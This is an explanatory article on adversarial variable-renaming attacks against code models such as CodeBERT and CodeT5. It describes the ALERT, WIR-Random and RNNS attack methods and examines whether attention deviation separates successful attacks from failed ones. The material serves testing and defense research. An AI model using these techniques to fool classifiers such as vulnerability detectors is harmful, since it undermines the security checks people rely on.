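# Using internal attention signals to detect adversarial inputs in code models

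## Adversarial code, attention and the kinds of input to be compared

A code model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, trained on source code. Programmers and researchers use code models to search code, summarise it and classify it, for example as vulnerable or safe. Someone can change a classifier's answer from right to wrong by editing a program without changing its behaviour, often by renaming one variable. Researchers call this an adversarial attack.

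The attacker changes only the input, so any trace of the attack must be either in the program's text, where a well-chosen variable name looks like any other, or in the values the model computes while producing its answer. Those values interest defenders, who want to know whether someone has tampered with an incoming program. They also interest testers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses before anyone else does and want to know which edits are worth trying.

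### The models and their tasks

Most of the experiments use CodeBERT (2020) and CodeT5 (2021), both tiny by 2026 standards. CodeBERT is an encoder. It turns a whole program into vectors, which suits classification. CodeT5 adds a decoder, so it can also generate text. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* that models of this type are trained in two stages. They are first pre-trained on a large body of unlabelled code, which for CodeBERT includes predicting masked tokens. They are then fine-tuned on labelled examples for one task.

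In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models for three tasks. The percentages are accuracies on unmodified programs.

| Task | What the model decides | Data | CodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Does this C function contain a vulnerability? | 27,318 functions from FFmpeg and Qemu | 63.76% | 63.83% |
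| Clone detection | Do these two Java methods do the same thing? | Pairs from the BigCloneBench benchmark | 96.97% | 98.08% |
| Defect prediction | Is this C or C++ program correct, and if not, which of three defects does it have? | Submissions to the programming site CodeChef | 86.69% | 88.54% |

In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT misclassifies more than a third of the benchmark's 2,732 test functions, about 990, with no attacker involved. Which functions it gets wrong depends partly on the training run. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, fine-tuned their own CodeT5 on the same dataset and reached 67.02% accuracy, so one copy of a model may correctly classify a function that another copy gets wrong.

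### A rename that changes the answer

The following function comes from the vulnerability dataset:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Here it is again with one variable renamed:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

Both versions check whether an offset is zero and return the same result for every input. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, report that a classifier built on CodeBERT got the first version right and the second wrong. An older attack, MHM, picks names at random from a fixed list. It also changed the classifier's answer, but it needed the name `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which any human reviewer would question.

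A compiler uses local variable names to tell variables apart and then discards them, but a code model has no step that discards them. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, splitting unfamiliar names into several, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. The model then looks up a learned vector for each piece, and everything it computes afterwards starts from those vectors. Renaming `buffer` to `queue` therefore changes the input vectors wherever the name appears. A long name changes the input more, because it splits into many pieces and lengthens the sequence. Training gives the model no particular reason to ignore these changes. Names usually give some indication of what code is for, so a classifier can lower its training error by relying on them.

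Du and colleagues set three conditions for an adversarial code example. The model must classify the original correctly and the edited version wrongly, the edited version must follow the syntax of the language, and it must behave identically to the original. To meet the last condition, the renaming tool that Yang and colleagues built renames only variables defined inside the snippet, changes every occurrence, and picks new names that do not already appear in the code.

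Other edits, such as inserting code that never runs, also preserve behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared renaming with this kind of dead code on 300 successful attacks, and found that the average edit distance from the original was 0.0458 for renaming and 0.3807 for dead code. They kept to renaming because it is harder to spot. Their findings about attention therefore concern only renaming, and inserted code could well affect attention differently.

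### Four kinds of input

A mutation is any edited version of a program that behaves the same as the original. The function above provides an example of each kind of input compared here.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The unmodified program from which an attack starts | The version with `buffer` |
| Adversarial example | A mutation that turns the model's correct prediction into a wrong one | The version with `queue` |
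| Failed mutation | A mutation that leaves the prediction unchanged | A version with `buf`, supposing the model still gets it right |
| Natural error | An unmodified program that the model gets wrong | The version with `queue`, supposing the project's own programmer had written it that way |

The first two rows are real results and the last two are invented for illustration. (Sun and colleagues call a failed mutation a "failure example".) The last row contains exactly the same text as the adversarial example, which could really occur. The two cases differ only in how the text came about, and identical text produces identical internal numbers, so nobody could tell them apart by examining the program and the model. A detector can therefore only exploit tendencies, for instance if attackers end up with names that programmers rarely choose in that context.

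Comparing adversarial examples with failed mutations is useful to someone testing a model. Both are edited versions of programs that the model classified correctly, and they differ only in whether the edit caused a misclassification. An internal signal that separates them therefore predicts whether an edit will cause one. The tester also has the original program and can measure every mutation against it.

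Comparing adversarial examples with natural errors is useful to a defender, or to an engineer checking wrong answers for signs of an attack. The model is wrong in both cases, and the question is whether anyone tampered with the input. The defender normally has no original to compare it against. A signal that rises whenever the model is about to make a mistake would work very well for the tester but be useless here, because it would also rise for the 990 ordinary mistakes. Good results on one comparison are therefore little evidence of good results on the other.

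Failed mutations pose another problem for the defender. The model still answers correctly, so they do no harm, but someone did attempt an attack. An alarm on a failed mutation is a success if the defender wants to catch attackers, but a false alarm if the aim is to protect predictions.

Natural errors rarely appear in attack experiments because an attack needs a correct classification to overturn. Yang and colleagues calculate their attack success rate, the share of attacked programs for which the search finds an adversarial example, over correctly classified programs only. Sun and colleagues took the original programs for their attention study from the training set, where the models make fewer mistakes and more programs are available to attack. This is a sensible way to collect adversarial examples and failed mutations, but it does not address the defender's comparison.

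### Computing an attention weight

A transformer is a stack of layers; CodeBERT has 12. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out a new vector per token, and that output vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Tokens exchange information inside a layer through self-attention, which runs several times in parallel in units called heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

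$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops these products from growing just because the vectors are long. The softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

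Take three tokens from the example, `return`, `buffer` and `offset`, and let $d = 4$, so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Suppose `offset` has the query $(2, 0, 1, 1)$. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| `buffer` | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
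| `offset` | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is its exponential divided by that total. So two thirds of the attention from `offset` goes to `buffer`. The queries of the other two tokens produce two more rows in the same way.

If we rename `buffer` to `queue` and the new name has the key $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, its dot product drops to 2, its exponential to 2.72, and the total to 6.44. The weights become 0.16 for `return`, 0.42 for `queue` and 0.42 for `offset`. The weights on `return` and `offset` nearly double, even though those tokens are unchanged, because the weights in a row always sum to 1. The new name also alters the hidden states from which the next layer computes its queries and keys.

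A full set of attention weights is unwieldy, with one square table per head per layer, so researchers condense it. Sun and colleagues take the largest weight across heads for each pair of tokens, then add up everything a token receives to get one score per token in each layer. They concede that the field has no agreed way of doing this. They then add the scores of the pieces of a split word, so `MessageDigest` gets the sum for `Message`, `Dig` and `est`. This means a new name can gain score simply by splitting into more pieces. AlignRate is the share of the original's five highest-scoring words that are also in the mutation's top five.

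### Why a high weight need not mean high influence

An attention weight measures how much of one token's value vector goes into another token's update within one head. It does not measure how much the final answer depends on the first token. If the value vector of `buffer` in the example were all zeros, the token would contribute nothing to the head's output despite its weight of 0.67. If all three tokens had the same value vector, the head would output that vector whatever the weights were, and the rename could shift attention without changing the head's output. Later layers can also cancel what an earlier head added.

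Attribution methods start from the output instead. They use the gradient, which measures how fast the output $F$ changes as the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ changes. Saliency takes the size of the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. Integrated gradients picks a neutral baseline input $\bar{X}$ with token vectors $\bar{x}_i$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $X$, and averages the gradient along the way:

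$$c_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{X}+\alpha(X-\bar{X}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients can disagree badly. For example, suppose a model takes a single number as input, and its output rises one for one with the input up to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 3 the gradient is zero, so saliency and input times gradient both give a score of 0. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first third of the path, so integrated gradients gives $3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1$, which is exactly how much the input raised the output. None of the three fits a rename perfectly, because a rename jumps from one vector to another, while saliency and input times gradient describe tiny changes to a vector and integrated gradients follows a path from an artificial baseline.

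Sun and colleagues use "model attention" for all of these scores, including both attention weights and gradients, and average the results of the three gradient methods. The difference between attention weights and gradients matters in practice because gradients require a full forward and backward pass through the model, whereas the attention weights of layer 6 are available as soon as that layer has run.

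### What earlier work found in attention and hidden states

Researchers asked whether attention reflects the structure of code before anyone used it to study attacks on code models. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs. They linked two tokens wherever the attention weight between them exceeded a cut-off, then compared these links with the program's syntax tree and with the flow of values between variables.

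The choice of cut-off strongly affected the results. Earlier studies had used 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of attention values. The links that survive mostly match the syntax tree, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the heads with the best precision often just point to the next token, and neighbouring tokens on a line are always related in the tree. A cut-off of 0.05 gave a better balance between correct links and missed ones. It also helped to overturn an earlier study's conclusion that syntax is best represented in the last two layers. Anand and colleagues, who also chose their heads by a different measure, found it fading in the deeper layers of encoder-only models such as CodeBERT.

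Even with the lower cut-off, attention captured only 30 to 40% of syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations. It linked names to other names, and keywords and punctuation to each other, but largely missed links between the two groups. In one example, the keyword `if` attends to `is` but not to the variable `ignore`, whose value the condition tests. This evidence does not establish Anand and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot properly follow program flow, because information can travel from one token to another through a third, and a weight below a cut-off can still matter. The links among names suggest that renaming one should disturb attention at the others, though the study did not test any attacks.

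Researchers use probes to read a model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that maps the hidden states at some layer $l$ to a probability for each of $C$ classes, $p_l: f^l(x;\theta) \to [0,1]^C$. The code model stays fixed while the probe is trained. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) used four probing tasks, for surface, syntactic, structural and semantic information. Sun and colleagues train a probe to predict the correct class from a middle layer so they can check whether a mutation is already pushing the model away from the right answer.

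A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present, because the probe may have been too simple to find it. Anand and colleagues grouped hidden states by the relation they were meant to encode and usually needed about twice as many groups as there were labels. This suggests that a linear probe, which can only draw straight-line boundaries, would not separate the labels.

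### How attacks choose names, and what they need to know

Three renaming attacks supply the adversarial examples in the study by Sun and colleagues.

ALERT, an attack by Yang and colleagues, masks a variable's name, uses a pre-trained code model to generate replacements that fit the context, and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the original name's. It substitutes these names greedily, starting with the variables that most affect the prediction. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm to recombine promising renames. Against CodeBERT, it succeeded on 53.62% of correctly classified programs in vulnerability detection and 27.79% in clone detection.

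WIR-Random replaces each name in turn with the placeholder "UNK" and records how much the model's output changes. It then substitutes random alternatives for the names, in order from most to least influential.

RNNS, by Zhang and colleagues, collects many variable names from real code and uses a separate encoder to turn each into a vector. Whenever a rename lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, RNNS computes the direction from the old name's vector to the new one's, combines it with the directions of earlier successful renames, and searches for the next candidates a step further in the combined direction. It accepts only names close to the original in meaning and length.

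ALERT, WIR-Random and RNNS are black-box attacks because they need only the model's output probabilities. A white-box attacker also has the weights and gradients and can use them to calculate which edits look promising. Sun and colleagues use gray-box access, which means output probabilities plus some internal values, such as the attention weights of early layers. They argue that real interfaces and local installations often expose such values for debugging. That is plausible for a model running on the tester's own machine, but their method doesn't work against a remote service that returns only a label. The three black-box attacks don't either, since they are guided by changes in the model's confidence. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, call attacks that need only labels "decision-based" and consider them more practical because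 they need less information. A defender who runs the model can read every weight, gradient and hidden state, but usually doesn't have the original program.

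## How attention differs between successful and failed attacks on CodeBERT and CodeT5

Sun and colleagues studied what separates a rename that fools a code model from one that doesn't. They attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5 on vulnerability detection, clone detection and defect prediction, using ALERT, WIR-Random and RNNS. For each of the 18 combinations of model, task and attack, they compared the model's attention on the adversarial examples with its attention on the failed mutations.

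### How the study pairs successes with failures

In each round, an attack produces a batch of mutations and submits them to the model. If one of them changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the mutation that lowered the model's confidence the most and starts the next round from it. Sun and colleagues limited each attack to 30 candidate names.

The researchers paired each adversarial example with one failed mutation, drawn at random from the last round of the same attack. Suppose a function has the variables `len` and `buffer`, and the first round has already renamed `len` to `size`. The second round tries `buf`, `data` and `queue` in place of `buffer`, and only `queue` changes the model's answer. The adversarial example then contains `size` and `queue`, and the failed mutation might contain `size` and `buf`. The two programs are nearly the same, so a difference in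 attention between them can't come from comparing unrelated programs.

Last-round failures are also near misses, because the earlier rounds have already lowered the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues measured only these failures, but they expect their findings to hold for early-round failures too. That is plausible, since early-round failures are usually closer to the original.

The table gives the number of adversarial examples in each setting, and so the number of pairs.

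| Task | Model | ALERT | WIR-Random | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 761 | 926 | 1,135 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5 | 916 | 1,160 | 664 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 973 | 1,249 | 1,688 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 761 | 889 | 1,173 |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 1,400 | 1,441 | 2,201 |
| Defect prediction | CodeT5 | 1,550 | 1,458 | 2,364 |

The full set of 22,709 pairs leaves some programs out, because a pair exists only where an attack succeeded. In clone detection, Sun and colleagues sampled 4,000 training items, the same number as in the test set, and ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 973 of them. The other three quarters contribute no failed mutations, although a tester would spend many queries on those programs.

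The original programs also come from the training set, and the models seem to handle familiar programs differently. In vulnerability detection, ALERT fooled CodeT5 on 916 of about 2,732 sampled training functions, or one in three. When Sun and colleagues later used ALERT to attack the same model on functions from the test set, it succeeded on 85.64%. Since CodeT5's predictions were much harder to change on training functions, its attention may also change less on them, but the study has no comparable attention figures for unseen programs.

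### Computing AlignRate

Sun and colleagues first run each program through a parser, which arranges it as a syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are the program's words: names, keywords, operators and brackets. Writing $T$ for the set of a program's five highest-scoring words,

$$\text{AlignRate} = \frac{|T_{\text{mutation}} \cap T_{\text{original}}|}{|T_{\text{original}}|}$$

A low AlignRate means a large attention deviation. Take the function from the vulnerability dataset in which `buffer` became `queue`, and suppose the scores produce these rankings (they are invented):

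| Rank | Original | Mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `buffer` | `queue` |
| 2 | `offset` | `offset` |
| 3 | `return` | `Buffer` |
| 4 | `==` | `->` |
| 5 | `Buffer` | `return` |

The words `offset`, `return` and `Buffer` appear in both lists, so AlignRate is 3/5, or 0.6, if `queue` counts as a new word. If `queue` counts as the same word as `buffer`, since it is the same variable in the same place, four words match and AlignRate is 0.8. The choice between these two rules matters a great deal.

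AlignRate is a coarse measure. It ignores order within the top five words, so `return` can drop from third to fifth place without changing it. But when a word slips from fifth to sixth place, AlignRate falls by 0.2, even if the word's score barely changes. As a rough baseline, two random choices of five words from a 100-word program would share 0.25 words on average, for an AlignRate of 0.05.

Sun and colleagues computed AlignRate from gradients, which give one ranking per program, and from self-attention, which gives a separate ranking at every layer. Their main comparison uses gradients.

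### The size of the difference

Average AlignRate was lower for adversarial examples than for failed mutations in both models. Each range in the table covers the settings for one model.

| Model | Adversarial examples | Failed mutations |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.19–0.32 | 0.21–0.43 |
| CodeT5 | 0.20–0.39 | 0.28–0.57 |

On average, an adversarial example keeps between one and two of the original's five most important words, and a failed mutation keeps between one and three. The result for failed mutations is more surprising, because the model gives the same answer even though at least two of the five words have typically changed, and in some settings four have. Either the model can reach the same answer by relying on quite different words, or AlignRate falls for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

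The ranges overlap, so an average typical of failed mutations in one setting is typical of adversarial examples in another. A tester therefore could not use the same cut-off in every setting.

Sun and colleagues found the difference significant using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.005). The test ranks the within-pair differences in AlignRate by size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If attention were unrelated to success, the two totals should be about equal. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed.

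With hundreds of pairs, even a slight tendency gives a tiny p-value, so a tiny p-value shows that the tendency is real but not how strong it is. If the adversarial example has the lower AlignRate in 55 pairs out of 100 and the failed mutation has it in the other 45, a simple test that only counts which side is lower gives p of about 0.37, so chance could easily explain the result. With the same split in 1,000 pairs, p is about 0.002, but anyone using AlignRate to guess which member of a pair is the adversarial example would still be wrong 45% of the time.

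The counts for one setting give a better idea of the strength. For ALERT against CodeBERT in clone detection, Sun and colleagues report how many of the 973 pairs fall at each extreme. The middle row is the remainder, calculated by subtraction.

| AlignRate | Adversarial examples | Failed mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 669 (69%) | 449 (46%) |
| In between | 286 (29%) | 425 (44%) |
| Above 0.8 | 18 (2%) | 99 (10%) |

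Read strictly, an AlignRate below 0.2 means that the two programs share none of their top five words. The band probably includes 0.2, which would allow one shared word. Otherwise, the 286 adversarial examples in the middle would have to keep almost three of the five words each to bring the average up to the reported minimum of 0.19.

Labeling every mutation in the lowest band as adversarial would catch 69% of the adversarial examples but wrongly flag 46% of the failed mutations. On this balanced set, the rule would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

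A real search is much less balanced, because most renames fail. If 100 of 10,000 mutations succeed and the rest behave like these last-round failures, the rule would flag 69 of the successful mutations and about 4,570 of the failed ones. Only 1.5% of the flagged mutations would be adversarial, compared with 1% of all mutations.

The top band is somewhat more useful, because discarding every mutation with an AlignRate above 0.8 removes 10% of the failures and only 2% of the successes. Attention deviation might therefore help a tester skip some mutations that are likely to fail, even though it is a poor way to recognise an attack. The figures are even less useful to a defender, who normally has no original to compare against and must also deal with natural errors, which the study leaves out.

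### Pairs in which the failed mutation deviates more

Sun and colleagues also measured how often the signal is reversed. For this they switched from gradients to self-attention weights, which take less computation, and used the weights from layer 6, the first layer where all the tasks show a clear difference. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the failed mutation had a lower AlignRate than the adversarial example.

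| Task | Model | ALERT | WIR-Random | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 9.86% | 16.07% | 11.97% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5 | 12.19% | 13.18% | 15.94% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 7.61% | 7.60% | 9.47% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 5.91% | 7.30% | 7.67% |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 13.56% | 16.09% | 15.26% |
| Defect prediction | CodeT5 | 13.86% | 16.11% | 13.95% |

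The 7.61% figure should not be read as an error rate, because the other 92.39% of pairs include ties, in which attention does not pick out the attack. With five words, AlignRate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the two members of a pair will often have the same value.

The failed mutation deviates more than the adversarial example in 7.61% of pairs, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many pairs are ties. A tester could try to identify the attack in each pair by picking the member that deviates more and guessing when they tie. With no ties, the tester would be right 92% of the time. With 60% ties, the adversarial example would deviate more in 32.39% of pairs, and the tester would be right 62% of the time. With 85% ties, accuracy would be about 50%, no better than chance.

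There is reason to think it is large in this setting. For ALERT against CodeBERT in clone detection, the difference in self-attention only becomes significant at layer 6, while most settings show a significant difference from the first layer. If the adversarial example deviated more in close to 92% of pairs at layer 6, it would be strange for layer 5 to show no significant difference.

Ties may also explain why clone detection looks best in the table. When an adversarial example keeps none of the original's top words, its AlignRate is zero, and no failed mutation can score lower. If most values are near zero, failed mutations will rarely score lower than successful ones, even if attention does little to distinguish them.

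### The direction of a deviation

In 2,848 pairs, about one in eight, the failed mutation deviated more than the adversarial example. Sun and colleagues randomly sampled 380 of these failed mutations and examined how the model's confidence in the correct answer had changed.

In 93.16% of the sample, or 354 cases, the confidence fell but not far enough to change the answer. The average drop was 36.39%, compared with 77.70% for successful adversarial examples. In the other 6.84%, or 26 cases, the model became more confident in the correct answer than it had been on the original. (The paper also prints this second figure as 7.37%, which would be 28 cases and would bring the total to more than 100%.)

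One of the two code cases in the paper shows the more common pattern. The model labels the original program correctly with a confidence of 0.96. Mutation A produces a relatively large attention deviation and lowers the confidence to 0.70, so the prediction stays correct. Mutation B produces a smaller deviation but changes the prediction.

Mutation A came closer to succeeding than a confidence of 0.70 might suggest. The model's final softmax squeezes its raw scores into the range from 0 to 1. With two classes, the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ undo this squeezing, and the answer changes when they fall below zero. Mutation A lowered the confidence from 0.96 to 0.70, which took the log-odds from 3.18 to 0.85, almost three quarters of the way to a wrong answer.

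The second case shows the rarer pattern. The model's confidence on the original program is only 0.63, so a small change would be enough to flip its answer. Mutation A noticeably shifts the model's attention but fails, raising the confidence to 0.69, while another mutation of the same program succeeds.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the direction of a deviation decides whether an attack works, rather than its size alone. A simplified model makes the idea precise. Suppose the model summarises a program as a vector $h$ and answers correctly whenever the margin $m(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is positive, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. A rename shifts the vector by some amount $\Delta$, and the new margin is

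$$m(h + \Delta) = m(h) + w \cdot \Delta$$

Only the part of the shift that lies along $w$ affects the answer. Let $w = (1, 0)$ and let the original have a margin of 2. Here are three possible renames:

| Rename | Shift $\Delta$ | Length of shift | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 4) | 4.1 | 1 | Still correct, less confident |
| Second | (−3, 1) | 3.2 | −1 | Wrong |
| Third | (1, 3) | 3.2 | 3 | Still correct, more confident |

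The first rename causes the largest shift, but most of that shift is in a direction that does not affect the answer. The second and third cause shifts of equal length with opposite effects, so length alone cannot distinguish them. AlignRate does not measure direction either, because it only counts the words that stay in the top five.

The two patterns in the manual analysis fit this picture, but their existence is not evidence about attention because they cover practically every possible failed mutation. In a two-class task, a mutation fails when the correct class keeps more than half of the probability, so the model's confidence in that class must have either fallen too little or not fallen at all.

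In 354 of the 380 failed attacks, the mutation moved the model towards the wrong answer, but not far enough. The other 26, about 7%, moved it the other way and are the only ones that went in the "wrong direction" in the everyday sense. The rest are failures of direction only in the geometric sense illustrated by the first rename in the table.

Sun and colleagues also infer the direction from the change in the model's confidence rather than measuring it in the attention scores. This works for describing an attack afterwards, but a tester who wants to save queries needs to know the direction before the model has finished. For that purpose, they later trained a probe on a middle layer as part of a search tool called AdvSel.

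### Does a renamed word count as the same word?

The link between attention and success depends on AlignRate measuring a change in the model. It may partly measure the rename.

The formula compares two sets of words. If it matches them by their text, `queue` does not match `buffer`, and every renamed variable that was in the original's top five drops out of the overlap. AlignRate then falls to 0.8 if one of the top five words was renamed and to 0.6 if two were, even if the model gives each position in the program exactly the same importance before and after the rename.

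Sun and colleagues do not say in the paper which rule they used. The formula, read literally, suggests that they compared the text. The lines in their released scripts that compare the two sets of words would show whether they did.

The rule matters even more when names repeat. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) lists as one advantage of renaming that a variable appears in several places, so one rename changes the input at each of them. If the top five can contain the same variable twice, as `buffer` could in the example, a single rename would cause a drop of 0.4.

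Comparing the text would lower AlignRate for both members of a pair, and might explain why even failed mutations keep so few of the original's top words. It does not necessarily explain the gap between the two members. If the last round tried several new names for one variable, as in the example with `queue` and `buf`, both members lose the same word, so something else must cause the gap.

The gap could arise mechanically if adversarial examples tend to rename more of the important words, and there are two reasons to expect this. First, Sun and colleagues say that members of a pair often differ by "just one additional mutation", and if the adversarial example has the extra rename, it has one more chance to lose a top word. Second, when the last round tries different variables, the successful rename is more likely to have hit a name that the model relies on, and such a name is also more likely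 to be in the top five. The adversarial example would then have the lower AlignRate because the attacker replaced an important word, even if the model did not redistribute its attention over the rest of the program.

This effect would be large enough to produce the reported gaps between adversarial examples and failed mutations, even if only some of the pairs lost an extra word. One lost word lowers the score by 0.2, while the corresponding ends of the two reported ranges differ by 0.02 and 0.11 for CodeBERT, and by 0.08 and 0.18 for CodeT5. This comparison is rough, since the corresponding ends may come from different settings.

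If lost names lower AlignRate, adversarial examples from attacks that rename fewer variables should have higher AlignRates, for the same model and task. RNNS could be used to test this, because Zhang and colleagues report that it replaces fewer variables than the attacks they compared it with.

A cleaner solution is to match words by position. Renaming a variable doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree, so every word in the mutation has exactly one counterpart in the original. One could also exclude the renamed variables from the comparison. Either method would remove the automatic penalty, but matching by position would still leave a smaller distortion, because a new name that splits into more tokens gets a higher score and can push another word out of the top five.

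### Does the explanation change because the answer did?

The second problem affects only the gradient results. A gradient method explains an output, and a classifier has one output for each class. Sun and colleagues describe their scores as gradients of the model's predictions but do not say which class's output they used.

If the scores were computed for the class the model predicted, the comparison is uneven. They would explain why the model chose the correct class for the original and the failed mutation, but why it chose the wrong class for the adversarial example. The scores would therefore differ even if the model worked the same way in both cases.

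With two classes the effect can be extreme. The probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises the probability of "safe" lowers the probability of "vulnerable" by the same amount. Input times gradient and integrated gradients then give every word the same score with the opposite sign:

| Word | Score for "safe" | Score for "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| `offset` | 0.2 | −0.2 |
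| `return` | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| `==` | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The top two words for "safe" are `buffer` and `offset`, and the top two for "vulnerable" are `==` and `return`. The two pairs share no words, although both columns describe the same model processing the same program. In the study, this would lower AlignRate for adversarial examples but not for failed mutations, which is the pattern Sun and colleagues found.

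Saliency would weaken the effect in their average because it ignores the sign of the gradient. The reversal would disappear if they also ranked the other two methods' scores by absolute value, or always explained the correct class. Defect prediction has four classes, so the scores for two classes are not exact opposites, but they would still measure different things.

Holding the class fixed would not entirely solve this problem. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes around a particular input. An adversarial example lies on the other side of the model's decision boundary, where the output may respond to other words. The scores may therefore change because the input crossed the boundary. Sun and colleagues favor the opposite causal order, in which growing attention deviations distort the model's internal representations until the prediction goes wrong, but the gradient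 results are consistent with both explanations.

The failed mutations could help separate the two accounts, since none of them changed the model's answer. If AlignRate falls steadily with the model's confidence among these mutations, the relationship does not depend on a changed answer. If AlignRate is unrelated to confidence among them and drops only when the answer changes, the difference probably comes from the change of answer.

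The model computes the self-attention weights in layer 6 before it produces an answer, so the answer cannot influence them. This objection therefore does not apply to the percentages of pairs in which the failed mutation deviates more, but the question about renamed words applies to them just as much.

Even attention weights don't show that the deviation causes the wrong answer. A rename changes the input vectors, which affect both the attention weights and the values those weights combine. Attention could shift as a side effect while the changed values cause the error. One could test this by running the model on an adversarial example with the original input's attention weights restored and checking whether the correct answer returns. Sun and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

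## The layers at which the difference appears

Each layer has its own self-attention weights, so Sun and colleagues could compute AlignRate layer by layer and see where adversarial examples begin to differ from failed mutations. They found a gap in the early layers that grew with depth in most settings. They concluded that the early deviation leads to the later error, but they did not test this.

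### From many heads to one score

Let $h_l^m[i,j]$ be the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$. With $H$ heads and $n$ tokens, the score $c_i$ of token $i$ is the sum of the largest weights it receives:

$$A_l[i,j] = \max_{m=1,\dots,H} h_l^m[i,j], \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_l[j,i]$$

Suppose a layer has two heads, and `buffer` receives these (invented) weights:

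| Attention from | Head 1 | Head 2 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| `buffer` | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| `offset` | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The score of `buffer` in this layer is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.67 = 1.47.

Because the score takes the maximum across heads, a token can score highly even when only one specialised head attends to it. The maximum also hides some changes. If a rename raised the weight from `return` in head 2 from 0.20 to 0.45, the score would stay at 1.47, because head 1 still has the larger value.

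The sum weights attention from every token equally. CodeBERT's classifier normally bases its prediction on the hidden state of a special token at the start of the input, but attention from a closing bracket counts as much as attention from that token. A rename could therefore lower AlignRate by shifting attention among tokens that hardly affect the prediction.

### Where the gap becomes detectable

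In 15 of the 18 settings, adversarial examples and failed mutations differ significantly from the first layer onwards. Chance alone would produce only about one such result in 18, even at a lenient threshold of p < 0.05. The three exceptions all come from CodeBERT on clone detection.

| Attack | Pairs | First layer with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| WIR-Random | 1,249 | 2 |
| RNNS | 1,688 | 5 |
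| ALERT | 973 | 6 |

Something about this combination of model and task delays the signal, but Sun and colleagues do not explain what. Small samples are not the reason. Only two of the 18 settings have more pairs than RNNS has here, and RNNS against CodeT5 on vulnerability detection gave a significant difference in layer 1 with just 664 pairs. The task alone is not the reason either, because CodeT5 also shows the difference from layer 1 on clone detection.

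A difference in layer 1 mostly reflects which names the attacker removed and which ones replaced them. The model computes that layer's queries and keys from each token's own vector and position, before any token has received information from another. A rename can therefore change the attention weight between two untouched tokens only by changing the softmax total or by shifting positions, which happens when the new name splits into a different number of tokens.

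Whether AlignRate counts a renamed variable as a new word also matters most here. In CodeT5 on vulnerability detection, the gap in layer 1 is 2.55%. If that means percentage points of AlignRate, then over eight pairs the adversarial examples lose about one more top-five word in total than the failed mutations. The extra rename in many adversarial examples could by itself produce a gap this large.

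### Why the gap grows

By the last layer, the gap in CodeT5 on vulnerability detection exceeds 24%, or more than one word out of five. A single extra rename can no longer explain the gap, unless the renamed variable fills several of the top five places. The late gap is therefore better evidence of a real change in the model than the early one.

Sun and colleagues report that the difference grows across layers for most models and tasks. They attribute this to small deviations in early layers that add up and intensify as they pass through later ones.

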